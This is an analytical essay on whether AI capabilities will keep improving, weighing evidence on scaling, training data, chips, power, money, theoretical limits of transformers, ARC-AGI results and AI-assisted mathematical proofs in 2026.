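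Algorithmic gains may well depend on growth in computing. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tried to account for the roughly 22,000-fold algorithmic gain that an earlier estimate implied for 2012 to 2023. The important innovations they tested at small scale, together with others they surveyed, explained less than a hundredfold gain. Most of the rest came from changes whose benefit grows with scale, above all the switch to transformers. If that is right, a freeze on the growth of computing would slow algorithmic progress as well. However, METR has found that growth in computing did not cause the recent speed-up in capabilities.

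In *On the Slow Death of Scaling* (2025), Sara Hooker, a computer scientist who formerly led research at the AI company Cohere, argues that size has become an unreliable guide to performance because newer small models often beat older ones many times larger. One of her examples is Meta's Llama 3 8B, which overtook Falcon 180B with less than a twentieth of its parameters. Llama 3 8B still used roughly a fifth of Falcon's computation, because it trained on about 15 trillion tokens, or almost 1,900 per parameter, compared with 20 for Chinchilla. Chinchilla's ratio gives the lowest loss for a given training budget, but a developer with millions of users also pays for every answer, and it can save money by training a smaller model for longer than the ratio recommends.

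Hooker's examples are good evidence that data quality and training methods can outweigh size, and that a company can waste a lot of money by adding parameters. They are weaker evidence that scale has stopped helping, because comparing an old large model with a new small one can't show whether the newer methods would work even better in a large model. Hooker doesn't predict that AI progress will end, but if she is right, more of it will come from people with good ideas and less from those with the biggest computing clusters.

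### Returns to reinforcement learning and longer answers

Newer methods of improving models also take increasing amounts of computation for each further gain. Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, argues in *How Well Does RL Scale?* (2025) that reinforcement learning is an expensive way to improve a model. He compared the two charts that OpenAI published with o1, one for training and one for inference. By his reading, the same rise in score took either 100 times more computation per answer or about 10,000 times more computation in reinforcement learning. Developers could afford the early gains only because they had been spending so little on this stage. Once reinforcement learning takes up a large share of the training budget, another tenfold increase in it multiplies the cost of the whole model.

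Ord gives a reason for this in another essay, *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025). In pretraining, a model receives a correction at every token, but in reinforcement learning it may write thousands of tokens and then learn only whether the final answer was right, which is at most one bit of information. He estimates that a model learns between a thousand and a million times less information per hour from reinforcement learning. His estimate doesn't measure how useful that information is. One bit about whether a long proof works may improve a model's mathematics more than thousands of bits about word choice in a news article.

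Ord also argues that much of the benefit of reinforcement learning comes from teaching models to use longer chains of thought. Developers can pay for training once, but someone has to pay for longer answers every time. The main evidence that this burden may not last is Epoch AI's price data. In 2025, Epoch found that the price of reaching a fixed score had been falling by a factor of 9 to 900 a year, depending on the test, so an answer too expensive to sell today may be cheap in a year or two. Falling prices only partly answer Ord, because they help people who want last year's performance, while he is mainly concerned with the cost of the next improvement at the frontier.

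The most detailed measurements of longer answers come from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) gave six models released between May 2025 and March 2026 far more tokens per task than usual. They summarised a model's earlier work when it grew too long and let the models submit new answers repeatedly. Because the token budgets grew by very different factors, the last column shows each gain per tenfold increase in budget.

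| Test | Usual budget, in tokens | Larger budget | Average gain, in points | Gain per tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 | 6.3 |
| TerminalBench (work on a command line) | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 | about 9 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 | about 1 |
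| HealthBench (medical advice) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 | 0.1 |

TerminalBench's average gain is almost as small as SWE-Bench Pro's only because the researchers raised its budget by little more than a third, and all six models were still improving at the limit. On HealthBench, by contrast, 625 times the tokens added almost nothing. The gains on the first two tests varied widely between models, and the FrontierMath result rests on only 12 problems.

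The runs also show why extra computation stops helping. When the models got no feedback on their answers, at least 92 percent of the runs on FrontierMath, SWE-Bench Pro and HealthBench ended well short of the token budget because the model kept submitting essentially the same answer. On TerminalBench, where a model can try a command and look at the result, a third of the runs used the whole budget. Telling models whether each answer was correct nearly doubled the gain from a larger budget on Humanity's Last Exam, from 8.3 to 15.5 points. Outside a test, such feedback exists for computer code and formal proofs but rarely for medical advice, so the gain from a larger budget probably depends on how easily a model can check its own work.

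These flat stretches depend on the model, however, and perhaps on the set-up. On FrontierMath, the two oldest models stopped improving earlier, while later ones generally benefited from larger budgets. Newer models also needed fewer tokens to solve a task on four of the six tests where McFadyen and colleagues measured it, which weakens Ord's worry about the cost of answers. The researchers tried only one simple set-up, and a better one might have produced gains even on HealthBench. On the other hand, their scores may be too generous, because they counted a task as solved if any submitted answer was right, whereas someone using the model would have to know which answer to pick.

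### Text

Each further gain takes more text, hardware, electricity and money, so progress depends on whether developers can get enough of them. The AI100 panel found constraints on data and computation, but also found that the next five years may surprise people as much as the last five. Both findings can be true if some of the shortages are temporary or if developers can find substitutes.

A shortage of training data can look the same whether it is a temporary obstacle or a lasting one. *Coupled Scaling* (2026) suggests several ways to tell the two apart. If longer training restores the old rate of improvement, the obstacle was temporary. If a different design does better on the same data, the old design was the problem. But if several good designs approach the same level of performance over a wide range of resources, that level is more likely to be a real limit.

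The supply of text became a concern partly because of Chinchilla. A thousandfold increase in computation would need 32 times as much text under the Chinchilla rule, compared with only 6 or 7 times as much under Kaplan's. Hoffmann and colleagues estimated that a model with a trillion parameters should see about 21 trillion tokens, and one with ten trillion parameters about 216 trillion. The 21 trillion figure is already close to the 20 to 30 trillion tokens that LeCun gives for nearly all public text.

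His figure is at the low end. In *Will we run out of data?*, Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2024) estimated the usable stock of public human text at about 300 trillion tokens, with a range from 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion, and expected developers to use all of it between 2026 and 2032. In the paper's first version, in 2022, they had expected high-quality text to run out before 2026. They changed the forecast because carefully filtered web pages had proved as useful as books and edited articles, and because models can benefit from training on the same text several times. At 20 tokens per parameter, 300 trillion tokens would support a run of about 2.7 × 10²⁸ operations, more than 200 times the scale of the largest runs around 2025. If computation per run grows fourfold each year, runs will reach that size in about four years. Developers who train small models on more tokens per parameter,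 as Meta did with Llama 3 8B, will use up the text sooner.

Developers can stretch a limited supply of text in several ways. Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, found that models can read the same text up to four times with almost the same benefit as from new text, after which the benefit fades. *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (2026) tested whether such methods lower the loss without making the model more capable. Across several ways of expanding a limited collection, models with the same loss on held-out text did equally well on tasks. The experiments were small compared with commercial training runs, so the result may not hold at that scale.

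The shortage of training data will be temporary if images, video, repeated text and text written by models keep lowering the loss on new human writing. It will last for subjects in which people have written little down and nobody can easily check what models write, such as the practical judgement of an experienced nurse. Models could then keep improving at mathematics while stalling in nursing, and the average score might not show it.

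### Chips, memory and electric power

In *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?* (2024), Epoch AI estimated how large a training run each physical input would allow by the end of the decade. It concluded that a run of about 2 × 10²⁹ operations would probably be feasible, well over a thousand times the largest runs around 2025. Electric power set the tightest limit, followed by chips. A run of that size would cut the reducible error by roughly three quarters if the corrected Chinchilla formula still held.

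Epoch AI expected that by 2030 a single training run could use chips equivalent to 20 million to 400 million H100s, the Nvidia processor that most AI companies were then using. The wide range comes mostly from two steps in production, which are making the high-bandwidth memory and packaging, which joins that memory to the processor. High-bandwidth memory consists of stacked chips that supply data fast enough to keep the processor busy. Supply was already tight by October 2025, when the South Korean company SK Hynix said it had sold its entire memory output for 2026.

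No physical limit prevents companies from building more factories, so this shortage should ease, but a new plant takes years to build. Memory makers may also hesitate to expand, because memory prices have collapsed several times before and the new demand could disappear. The shortage could last if manufacturers never trust the demand enough to expand, or if a war or blockade cuts off Taiwan, where TSMC makes most of the leading AI processors.

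Electricity raises a similar problem of timing. A cluster of 100,000 H100s, including cooling and other equipment, needs about 150 megawatts, roughly as much as a small city. *Scaling Intelligence* (2025), by Epoch AI and EPRI, an American research institute for the electricity industry, estimated that the largest training runs in 2030 will draw between 4 and 16 gigawatts. A large nuclear reactor supplies about one gigawatt. The total demand from data centres is less alarming. The International Energy Agency's *Energy and AI* (2025) calculated that all data centres used about 1.5 percent of the world's electricity in 2024 and projected that they would use just under 3 percent in 2030.

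The main difficulty is therefore getting several gigawatts of power to one place quickly, since power stations and transmission lines often take longer to build than data centres. Developers can avoid some of the delay by generating power on site or by spreading a training run over several locations connected by fast links. More efficient chips also reduce the power needed. Power would become a lasting limit if governments or local opposition permanently stopped new power stations and data centres, or if efficiency stopped improving while demand kept multiplying. Otherwise, it is more likely to slow the growth of training runs than to end it.

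### Money

Bengio and colleagues put the cost of computation for one frontier training run at about $500 million. At constant prices, three more tenfold increases in computation would raise that to $500 billion, more than almost any company's annual revenue. Under the corrected Chinchilla formula, those three increases would remove about 70 percent of the remaining reducible error, with the last contributing much less than the first. Better chips and algorithms will lower the price, but an investor would have little reason to pay for the third increase based on the formula alone.

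Whether anyone does pay depends on what the models can earn. Investors have so far financed growth because they expect later income, so the AI100 panel's judgement that AI "is not yet paying its way" is a warning. If each new model can do work that people could not previously give to a machine, its developer may recover even a very large training cost. But if most customers are content with what they already have, a better model will bring in little extra money however well it does on tests. A shortage of money is most likely to last in this second case, because investors would have no reason to return.

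Money can also run out much faster than the other inputs. Epoch AI's physical limits concern the end of the decade, but investors can change their minds within a quarter. The best score could then plateau while text, chips and power were all still available. Researchers would probably keep finding more efficient algorithms, though more slowly, so a developer that raised new money a few years later could take the next step for less than it costs today.

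## Limits said to be built into the models

Some critics believe language models would hit a limit even with unlimited text, chips and money, because of how the models work. Several of their arguments rest on sound mathematics. How much each argument proves depends on whether it applies only to models that answer immediately or also to models that write out their reasoning, run programs and check their results.

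### What one pass through the layers can compute

A transformer has a fixed number of layers, so it performs the same number of consecutive steps for every token, however hard the question is. Some problems need more consecutive steps as they get longer, so a transformer that answers immediately can't solve them beyond a certain length.

William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal formalized the argument in *The Parallelism Tradeoff* (2023). They proved that a circuit of constant depth can compute anything a transformer computes in one pass, provided the precision of the transformer's numbers grows only slowly with the length of the input. The circuit may get wider as the input gets longer, but its depth stays fixed. It consists of threshold gates, which switch on when enough of their inputs are on. A transformer can therefore do a huge number of computations in parallel, which is why it trains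 quickly on modern chips, but very few in sequence.

Suppose someone rearranges five cups a thousand times and gives a model the list of moves. To find where the first cup ends up, the model has to combine all the moves in order. Most computer scientists believe that no constant-depth circuit of reasonable size can do this for lists of every length. Nobody has proved it, so the limit depends on their being right.

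The difficulty disappears if the model writes down the cup's position after each move, because each new line depends only on the previous line and one more move. In *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2024), Merrill and Sabharwal calculated how much this writing helps. If the number of written steps grows only with the logarithm of the input's length, it helps slightly. If the number grows in proportion to the length, a transformer can solve problems like the cup problem. If it can grow as any fixed power of the length, a transformer can solve exactly the problems that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time, which covers most of what people use computers for. A model with a code interpreter can write even less, because a program of a few lines can track the cups.

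The conclusion therefore holds for a model that has to answer at once, but not for a reasoning model. The later result, however, shows only that suitable parameters exist, not that training will find them or that anyone will want to pay for the long chains of thought. LeCun has long complained that a language model spends the same computation on an easy token as on a hard one. A model that writes out its steps can spend more computation on harder problems, though perhaps inefficiently, because it has to turn every intermediate result into words.

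### Errors that accumulate

LeCun's best-known technical argument, which he has made in lectures since 2023, is that errors accumulate as a model writes. He supposes that each token has a probability e of leading the answer away from everything that would have been correct. As in the earlier calculation for long tasks, errors are independent and permanent, so an answer of n tokens is correct with probability

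(1 − e)ⁿ

If each token had a one in a thousand chance of being wrong, an answer of 10,000 tokens would almost never be correct. LeCun concludes that nobody can fix this without a major redesign.

Toby Ord found a similar pattern in METR's measurements of whole tasks. In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), he proposed that an agent runs a constant risk of failure for every minute that the task would take a skilled person. Success then falls off like the number of atoms in a radioactive sample, and the agent's 50 percent time horizon H is its half-life. Its chance of completing a task of length t is

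success = 0.5^(t/H)

An agent that completes 10-hour tasks 50 percent of the time would complete only 3.2-hour tasks 80 percent of the time and 9-minute tasks 99 percent of the time. These figures support an objection to METR's chart by the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus. In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, he argues that the main problem with these systems is reliability, and that a test requiring only 50 percent success does not measure it.

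Ord has since changed his mind about the constant rate. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) cites later analyses, including one by Ord himself, in which the risk seems to fall as a task goes on. They add an exponent κ to the formula:

success = 0.5^((t/H)^κ)

At κ = 1 the formula is the same as Ord's first model, and when κ is below 1 the risk falls over time. One of these analyses put κ between 0.6 and 0.9 for leading models and near 0.37 for people. The table applies the formula to an agent with a 10-hour horizon.

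| | Constant risk (κ = 1) | κ = 0.9 | κ = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longest task at 80% success | 3.2 hours | 2.8 hours | 1.5 hours |
| Longest task at 99% success | 9 minutes | 5 minutes | 31 seconds |
| Success on a 100-hour task | 0.1% | 0.4% | 6% |

A falling risk of failure weakens LeCun's argument, since very long tasks become much less hopeless. But the agent also fails more often on short tasks, which strengthens Marcus's objection. In December 2025, METR first estimated Claude Opus 4.5's time horizon at 4 hours 49 minutes for 50 percent success and only 27 minutes for 80 percent success. With a constant risk, the 80 percent figure would have been about an hour and a half.

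But the risk may not fall during a task. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* points out that a mixture of easier and harder tasks produces the same curve. Suppose an agent has a half-life of 2 hours on half of its tasks and 40 hours on the rest. Across all tasks, its failure rate falls from 15 percent in the first hour to less than 3 percent in the eleventh, although the risk never changes within either group. To tell whether the risk falls during a task, researchers have to run the agent many times on the same task. The answer matters to users because if the agent always completes some tasks and never completes others, they can learn which ones to give it, but they can't do that if success on every task depends on chance.

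LeCun's formula also assumes that no error can be repaired, which is its weakest premise. In September 2026 a group of OpenAI's agents produced a proof about the equations of fluid flow after writing about 130 billion tokens, according to The Pioneer's *OpenAI says its AI has solved the Navier-Stokes Millennium Prize problem* (2026). Under the formula, a text that long would have an even chance of containing no fatal error only if the error rate were about five per trillion tokens. The agents surely made far more mistakes than that, but a mistake in an abandoned attempt wastes only time and money. Checking helps even when it misses some errors. A task of 100 steps with a 1 percent error rate per step succeeds 37 percent of the time, but if the agent catches and repairs nine errors out of ten, it succeeds 90 percent of the time.

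Some outputs are easier to check than others. In *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models*, Majumdar (2026) derives an upper bound on the accumulated error for outputs in which each part depends mainly on nearby parts, with computer code as his example. For long free-form writing, where any part can depend on any other, he derives a lower bound. Errors can also share a cause, and then more attempts help little. A model that misunderstands a question will often repeat its wrong answer, as McFadyen and colleagues saw when models with large token budgets kept resubmitting the same answer.

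LeCun instead wants to build a system that would compare several plans in an abstract form before it acts. In *V-JEPA 2*, Assran, Bardes and colleagues (2025) trained an early version on more than a million hours of video and then on less than 62 hours of robot recordings. It could plan how a robot arm should pick up and place objects in laboratories that were new to it. The experiment supports his design for short physical tasks, but it doesn't test whether language models have to fail at long ones.

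### Invented facts

Researchers call a model's fluent but false statements hallucinations. Mohsin, Umer and colleagues (2025) argue in *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* that no amount of scaling can eliminate them. In their first proof, they number all possible language models and all possible questions. They then define the correct answer to question 1 as something other than model 1's answer, the correct answer to question 2 as something other than model 2's answer, and so on, so every model gets at least one question wrong. A second theorem extends this to infinitely many wrong answers per model. The formula in its proof appears to guarantee only one, but listing every model infinitely many times would fix this.

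The construction works because it defines the true answers as different from the ones the models give. The capital of France does not depend on what any model writes, so the theorem does not rule out a model that answers every question about capitals correctly. Another of their proofs concerns a question that programmers do ask about their code, which is whether a program will eventually finish. Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no program can answer this correctly for every program. A language model is also a program, so if it always answers yes or no, it must be wrong about infinitely many cases. But those errors can still be a tiny share of the questions that people ask, and every other computer program has the same limit.

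Their most practical result concerns arbitrary facts, such as birthdays, which a model can't work out from other facts. The more of these facts a model has to learn, the more examples it needs. This is a good reason not to rely on a model's memory for obscure details, but a model that can search a database doesn't need to remember them.

Majumdar complains that such proofs show that failures must occur but not how many to expect. He instead calculates a ceiling for each task, the share of the uncertainty about the right output that the input removes. For example, a request for a restaurant recommendation might have four equally likely right answers, depending on the city and the guest's tastes. If naming the city rules out two of them, it removes one of the two bits of uncertainty, and the ceiling is 50 percent. Adding the guest's tastes raises it to 100 percent. Formal proofs and fully specified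 programs already have a ceiling of 100 percent, but no extra information can raise the ceiling for creative writing that far, because readers disagree about what is good. Majumdar finds some support in test scores, since the best results on most writing tests have levelled off well below the maximum, while those on mathematics tests have levelled off near it. However, his ceiling applies equally to a human writer with the same instructions, so it is hardly a flaw of language models.

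Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, make a distinction missing from all these arguments, between wrong answers and invented ones. They calculate that if 20 percent of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, a base model should get at least about 20 percent of birthday questions wrong. But a model that replies "I don't know" has not invented anything. They say hallucination persists largely because tests give one point for a correct answer and none for a wrong answer or an admission of ignorance, so developers who want high scores end up with models that guess.

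Their remedy is to state a confidence threshold t in the question and deduct t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. With a threshold of 75 percent, a wrong answer loses 3 points. A model that is 60 percent sure would then lose 0.6 points on average by answering, while one that is 80 percent sure would gain 0.2. Alongside the paper, OpenAI published an example of the trade-off from a test of short factual questions. Its older model o4-mini answered 24 percent correctly and 75 percent wrongly. A small version of GPT-5 answered 22 percent correctly and 26 percent wrongly, and declined the rest. The newer model gave slightly fewer correct answers, but only about a third as many wrong ones. When a model abstains, the user still lacks the answer, and abstaining reduces errors only to the extent that the model can judge how likely it is to be right.

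### Problems longer or stranger than the examples

On another view, a language model solves a problem by matching it to pieces of similar problems in its training data. If the problem combines familiar steps in an unfamiliar way, or needs many more of them, the model has nothing to match it to and fails, whatever its size.

Dziri, Lu and colleagues made the early case for such limits in *Faith and Fate* (2023). GPT-4 multiplied two three-digit numbers correctly only 59 percent of the time. When the researchers trained the older GPT-3 specifically on multiplication, it was almost perfect on numbers of the sizes it had practised but failed on larger ones. In *From Explicit CoT to Implicit CoT* (2024), Deng, Choi and Shieber taught a very small model to multiply with written steps, then gradually removed the steps. It then multiplied nine-digit numbers with up to 99 percent accuracy without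 writing out any steps, while ordinary training failed beyond four digits. Transformers can therefore learn long multiplication with the right training, though this experiment did not test whether the skill carries over to numbers longer than those in the training.

The dispute revived in June 2025, when Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple published *The Illusion of Thinking*. They compared reasoning models with similar models that answered directly, using four puzzles whose difficulty they could raise step by step. In one, the Tower of Hanoi, a player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for N disks takes 2ᴺ − 1 moves, so 5 disks need 31 moves and 10 need 1,023. A program checked every move that a model listed.

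On easy puzzles, the direct models did as well or better. Reasoning helped at medium difficulty, and beyond a certain size both kinds of model failed every time. As the puzzles neared that size, the reasoning models wrote shorter chains of thought, although they had plenty of tokens left. Giving the models the correct procedure for the Tower of Hanoi did not help much. The length of the solution also didn't predict failure. Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved the 31-move Hanoi puzzle almost every time but failed at a river-crossing puzzle that takes 11 moves, perhaps because the river puzzle is much rarer on the internet.

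Alex Lawsen replied within days in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (2025). He noted that the river puzzles with six or more pairs of travellers had no solution, so the researchers had wrongly counted these as failures by the models. He also argued that the longest Tower of Hanoi solutions would not fit into the token limit, and he got good results when he asked for a program that prints the moves instead of the moves themselves. His first objection is decisive for the larger river puzzles, but the one about length is weaker. If a move takes about ten tokens, a limit of 64,000 tokens is enough for 12 disks, and the models were already failing at between 8 and 10. Varela and colleagues repeated the experiments in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025). They found that the models easily solved very large river puzzles that had solutions, but still had trouble with the Tower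 of Hanoi at around 8 disks, even when they could work in stages.

Accumulated error explains much of the Hanoi result. A model that gets each move right 99.9 percent of the time would complete all 1,023 moves without a mistake only 36 percent of the time. Meyerson and colleagues tested a remedy in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025). They gave a small language model one move at a time, took several votes on each and discarded suspicious answers. The system solved the puzzle with 20 disks, which takes 1,048,575 moves, without an error. People had split up the problem and supplied the strategy, so the model did not discover how to solve it, but the experiment shows that a long chain of model outputs does not have to go wrong.

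### ARC-AGI and the software around the model

François Chollet, a computer scientist, designed a test called ARC in 2019 because puzzles with known solutions can't show whether models learn anything new. Each task shows a few pairs of coloured grids that follow an unstated rule, and the solver has to apply the rule to a new grid. When the ARC Prize Foundation launched a harder version, ARC-AGI-2, in March 2025, models without reasoning scored zero and reasoning models scored in the low single digits, although at least two people had solved each task. By February 2026 Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think had scored 84.6 percent, a result the foundation verified.

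ARC-AGI-3, which followed in March 2026, replaces the grids with small games that come without instructions, so the player has to work out the rules and the goal by trying things. People can solve all the games. The best frontier model scored about half a percent at launch, according to the ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026). The scoring penalises players who need more actions than people do, so a model can solve some levels and still score this low. In July, Claude Opus 5 reached 30.16 percent. On 3 September, GPT-6 Astra received two scores, 62.7 and 99.9 percent, according to the foundation's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026).

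The difference in scores came from the harness, the software that connects a model to the game. It sends the model what is on the screen, carries out the model's actions and controls how much of the earlier play stays in the model's context. A game can take hundreds of actions, and if the harness drops the part where the model worked out that red tiles are doors, the model has to work it out again. The lower score came from the foundation's standard harness, which treats all companies' models alike, and the higher one from a harness with features OpenAI designed to manage context.

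The standard score is the right one for comparing models and measuring how fast they have improved since March. The higher score is better evidence of what a well-equipped system can do. On either score, models had almost none of this skill in the spring and a good deal of it by the autumn. Developers knew the format by then and could practise on similar games, which probably accounts for some of the rise. The foundation does not claim that Astra has general intelligence, and even an unfamiliar game has clear rules and gives quick feedback, unlike most unfamiliar situations at work.

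### What the proofs of 2026 establish

Another argument is that language models can't produce new knowledge, because they learn to imitate human text and imitation can only recombine what that text contains. Mathematics provides the clearest test of this claim, because a correct proof of an open problem is new knowledge.

On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had produced with an internal version of Claude. The hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859, concerns how far the distribution of prime numbers can stray from its expected pattern. The proof is about 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language whose kernel, a small program, checks every logical step by fixed rules. The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities, which maintain the language and its main library of mathematics, certified that the statement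 and the proof are correct, as Mint reported in *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

Such a certificate could be wrong if the code proved an easier statement, if it relied on a hidden assumption, or if the checking program had a bug. The reviewers looked for all three. Two independent tools confirmed that the theorem matches Mathlib's existing definition of the hypothesis. Andrew Sutherland of MIT published a log showing that the five main theorems use only Lean's three standard axioms, according to unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026). Several separately written checkers also accepted the proof, including two that have been formally proved never to accept an incorrect one. *Гипотеза Римана* (2026) reports that no completed check had found an error as of 22 November, when some additional checks were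 still running, including a second pass by Lean's own kernel over the whole exported proof.

Sutherland's log also covers a generalised hypothesis about the Dirichlet L-functions, a family of related functions, but not the broader versions that mathematicians have proposed. The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers a million dollars for a solution to the Riemann hypothesis, still listed it as unsolved on 22 November. Its rules require publication, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance by mathematicians. Its president has said that the rules date from "a pre-AI era", according to International Business Times Australia's *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

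The evidence for two other proofs is thinner. In September, OpenAI announced a result on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. It shows that a smooth flow under a smooth force can reach infinite speed in a finite time, which settles two of the Clay Institute's four versions of the problem. OpenAI checked the proof in Lean and published it. In November, outside mathematicians thought it "appears correct" but still had not fully vetted it, according to HeadTopics' *Anthropic researcher says Claude AI produced a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*. On the same day as the Riemann proof, Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University announced a stronger result, in which no outside force acts on the fluid. Nobody outside their team had checked it when Hindustan Times published *Prime-number puzzle & fluid equations*. The proof depends on a numerical certificate that they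 had yet to release, according to Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems*.

The Riemann proof refutes the claim that these systems can't produce new knowledge. Recombining existing ideas is less limiting than the claim implies, since every theorem follows from axioms that mathematicians already have, and the hard part is finding the proof. Reinforcement learning also rewards a model for correct results, whether or not they resemble anything a person has written.

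The models' share of the credit is less certain. Alpöge chose the approach and steered the work towards a simpler version of the problem. He says Claude then "far outpaced" him and supplied key steps in mathematics he had not yet mastered. OpenAI's agents worked for 88 hours with less human direction, but Buckmaster asked whether the underlying model had learned from his and Alpöge's drafts, which they had written with OpenAI's tools. OpenAI denied that its researchers or agents saw the drafts, but couldn't rule out that anonymised data from the pair's sessions had helped improve its models. OpenAI also tried the system on all six open Clay problems and announced a solution to only one.

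A narrower doubt is whether the models can invent new concepts. In March 2026 the mathematician Terence Tao said that people prize the Riemann hypothesis partly because they expect its proof to need a new kind of mathematics or a new connection between distant fields, according to Understanding AI in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*. Nobody can yet say whether the Claude-led proof contains either, because nobody fully understands it. That may change soon, since one team has compressed the proof to about 76,000 lines, according to Datta (2026) in *Claude AI-led proof may have finally unlocked 167-year-old math riddle*.

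### Learning on the job

A new employee gets better at a job over months, but a language model with fixed parameters and limited context loses whatever it works out in one session unless someone stores it. If most valuable work depends on experience of a particular workplace, better training won't make up for this loss.

The description fits current products, and developers have only partial remedies. An agent can keep notes in a file and read them later. The two scores on ARC-AGI-3 suggest that this sort of help can make a large difference, since the same model did far better when its harness handled the record of earlier play well. But the model has to reread its notes every time, and it can't write down a skill as easily as a fact. Developers also train new models partly on how people used the old ones, which is a kind of learning from experience, but it is slow and isn't specific to any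 one user.

A model's parameters can also change during use. The best evidence from 2026 is *Learning to Discover at Test Time*, in which Yuksekgonul and colleagues kept training an openly available model by reinforcement learning while it worked on a single problem. The model improved the best known bound in a problem of Paul Erdős and wrote faster code for graphics chips than the best earlier entries in a competition, at a cost of a few hundred dollars per problem. But the method requires a numerical score to optimize, and it was designed to produce one excellent answer rather than a model that stays better at everything it did before.

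Lasting improvement is harder because training on a new task tends to damage old skills. Majumdar derives that extra training shifts a model's limited capacity towards the patterns of the new task, and that this damages another task more the less the two have in common. Shenfeld and colleagues reduced the problem in *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning* (2026). They showed a model a worked example, then trained the same model to give similar answers without seeing it. A single model learned several skills in a row this way without getting worse at the earlier ones. Of the supposed limits, this one still has the most evidence in its favour, because no published experiment comes close to a model that learns on the job for a year, as a person does, but nothing in the research suggests it can't be overcome.

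### Whether a model with tools is still a language model

Models overcame many of these limits once developers added something, such as written steps, a code interpreter, a better harness or a proof checker. Marcus's 2022 essay, *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall*, was about the limits of pure scaling, and he recommended hybrid systems that combine neural networks with symbolic ones, which follow explicit rules. He now credits much of the recent progress to code interpreters, verification and harnesses, and calls it a vindication of the hybrid approach he has long argued for.

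Marcus has a strong case. The theory confirms that a transformer which answers in a single pass has a restricted range, and the Riemann proof would persuade nobody without Lean. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* contrasts the "fuzzy and statistical" workings of AI models with the strictly literal proof checker, which belongs to an older tradition of computing. Someone who said in 2022 that larger pretraining runs alone would not produce reliable reasoning was right about that method. Marcus is less convincing when he cites Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, as support. His piece *Sam Altman concedes that we need major breakthroughs beyond mere scaling* quotes Altman as betting that a new architecture will bring as big a gain as the transformer did over its predecessor, but Altman could expect a better design without believing that the present one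 has stopped improving.

Those who call the limits temporary can reply that the network still writes the reasoning steps, the programs and the Lean code, while the checker only accepts or rejects them. They can compare the network to a mathematician who uses paper and a computer. They can also point to a case in which the symbolic part became unnecessary. In 2024 Google DeepMind reached silver-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad with systems that relied on Lean. In 2025 both Google DeepMind and OpenAI reached gold-medal level, solving five of the six problems, with models that wrote their proofs in ordinary language and used no proof checker during the contest. Marcus can't attribute the 2025 results to a proof checker used during the contest, but he could still claim some of the credit for rules, because programs that check answers may have played a large part in training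 those models.

Both answers are right, but about different methods. Models that relied on pretraining alone and had to answer immediately did have these limits, and Marcus deserves credit for insisting on them. In the systems that companies sell, most of the limits lasted a few years at most, and a forecaster who treated them as permanent would have been badly wrong. Only claims about these systems are much use for predicting what AI will do, because developers can add tools much faster than they can invent a new architecture.

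Marcus's explanation has one testable consequence. If checkers account for much of the progress, that progress should be fastest in mathematics and programming and slower where no program can tell a good result from a bad one. Understanding AI similarly suggested after the Riemann proof that models might solve the hardest problems in mathematics and still struggle to plan a wedding. The philosopher Dan Williams (2026) takes a compatible position in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*. He accepts that AI is rapidly becoming more capable and rejects confident predictions of a wall, but he expects progress to be more uneven, and its effects on the world more gradual, than the enthusiasts do.

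## Extending a trend without assuming that it must continue

A forecaster who finds no permanent limit still has to estimate how fast models will improve and how certain that estimate can be. The usual method is trend extrapolation, which extends a measured pattern into the future, with a range of error and under stated conditions.

*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) describes a typical forecast of this kind, which Cotra made in January 2026. The best model at that time could complete, about half the time, software tasks that take a skilled person about five hours. That length had been doubling a little less than twice a year since 2019, so continuing the trend would bring it to just under 20 hours by the end of 2026. Cotra set her median higher, at 24 hours, because recent growth might be faster. She put her 20th percentile at 15 hours and her 80th at 40, which left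 a 40 percent chance that the result would fall outside that range. The forecast also depends on conditions such as developers continuing to release models and researchers still being able to measure them. By March, she thought her numbers were much too low.

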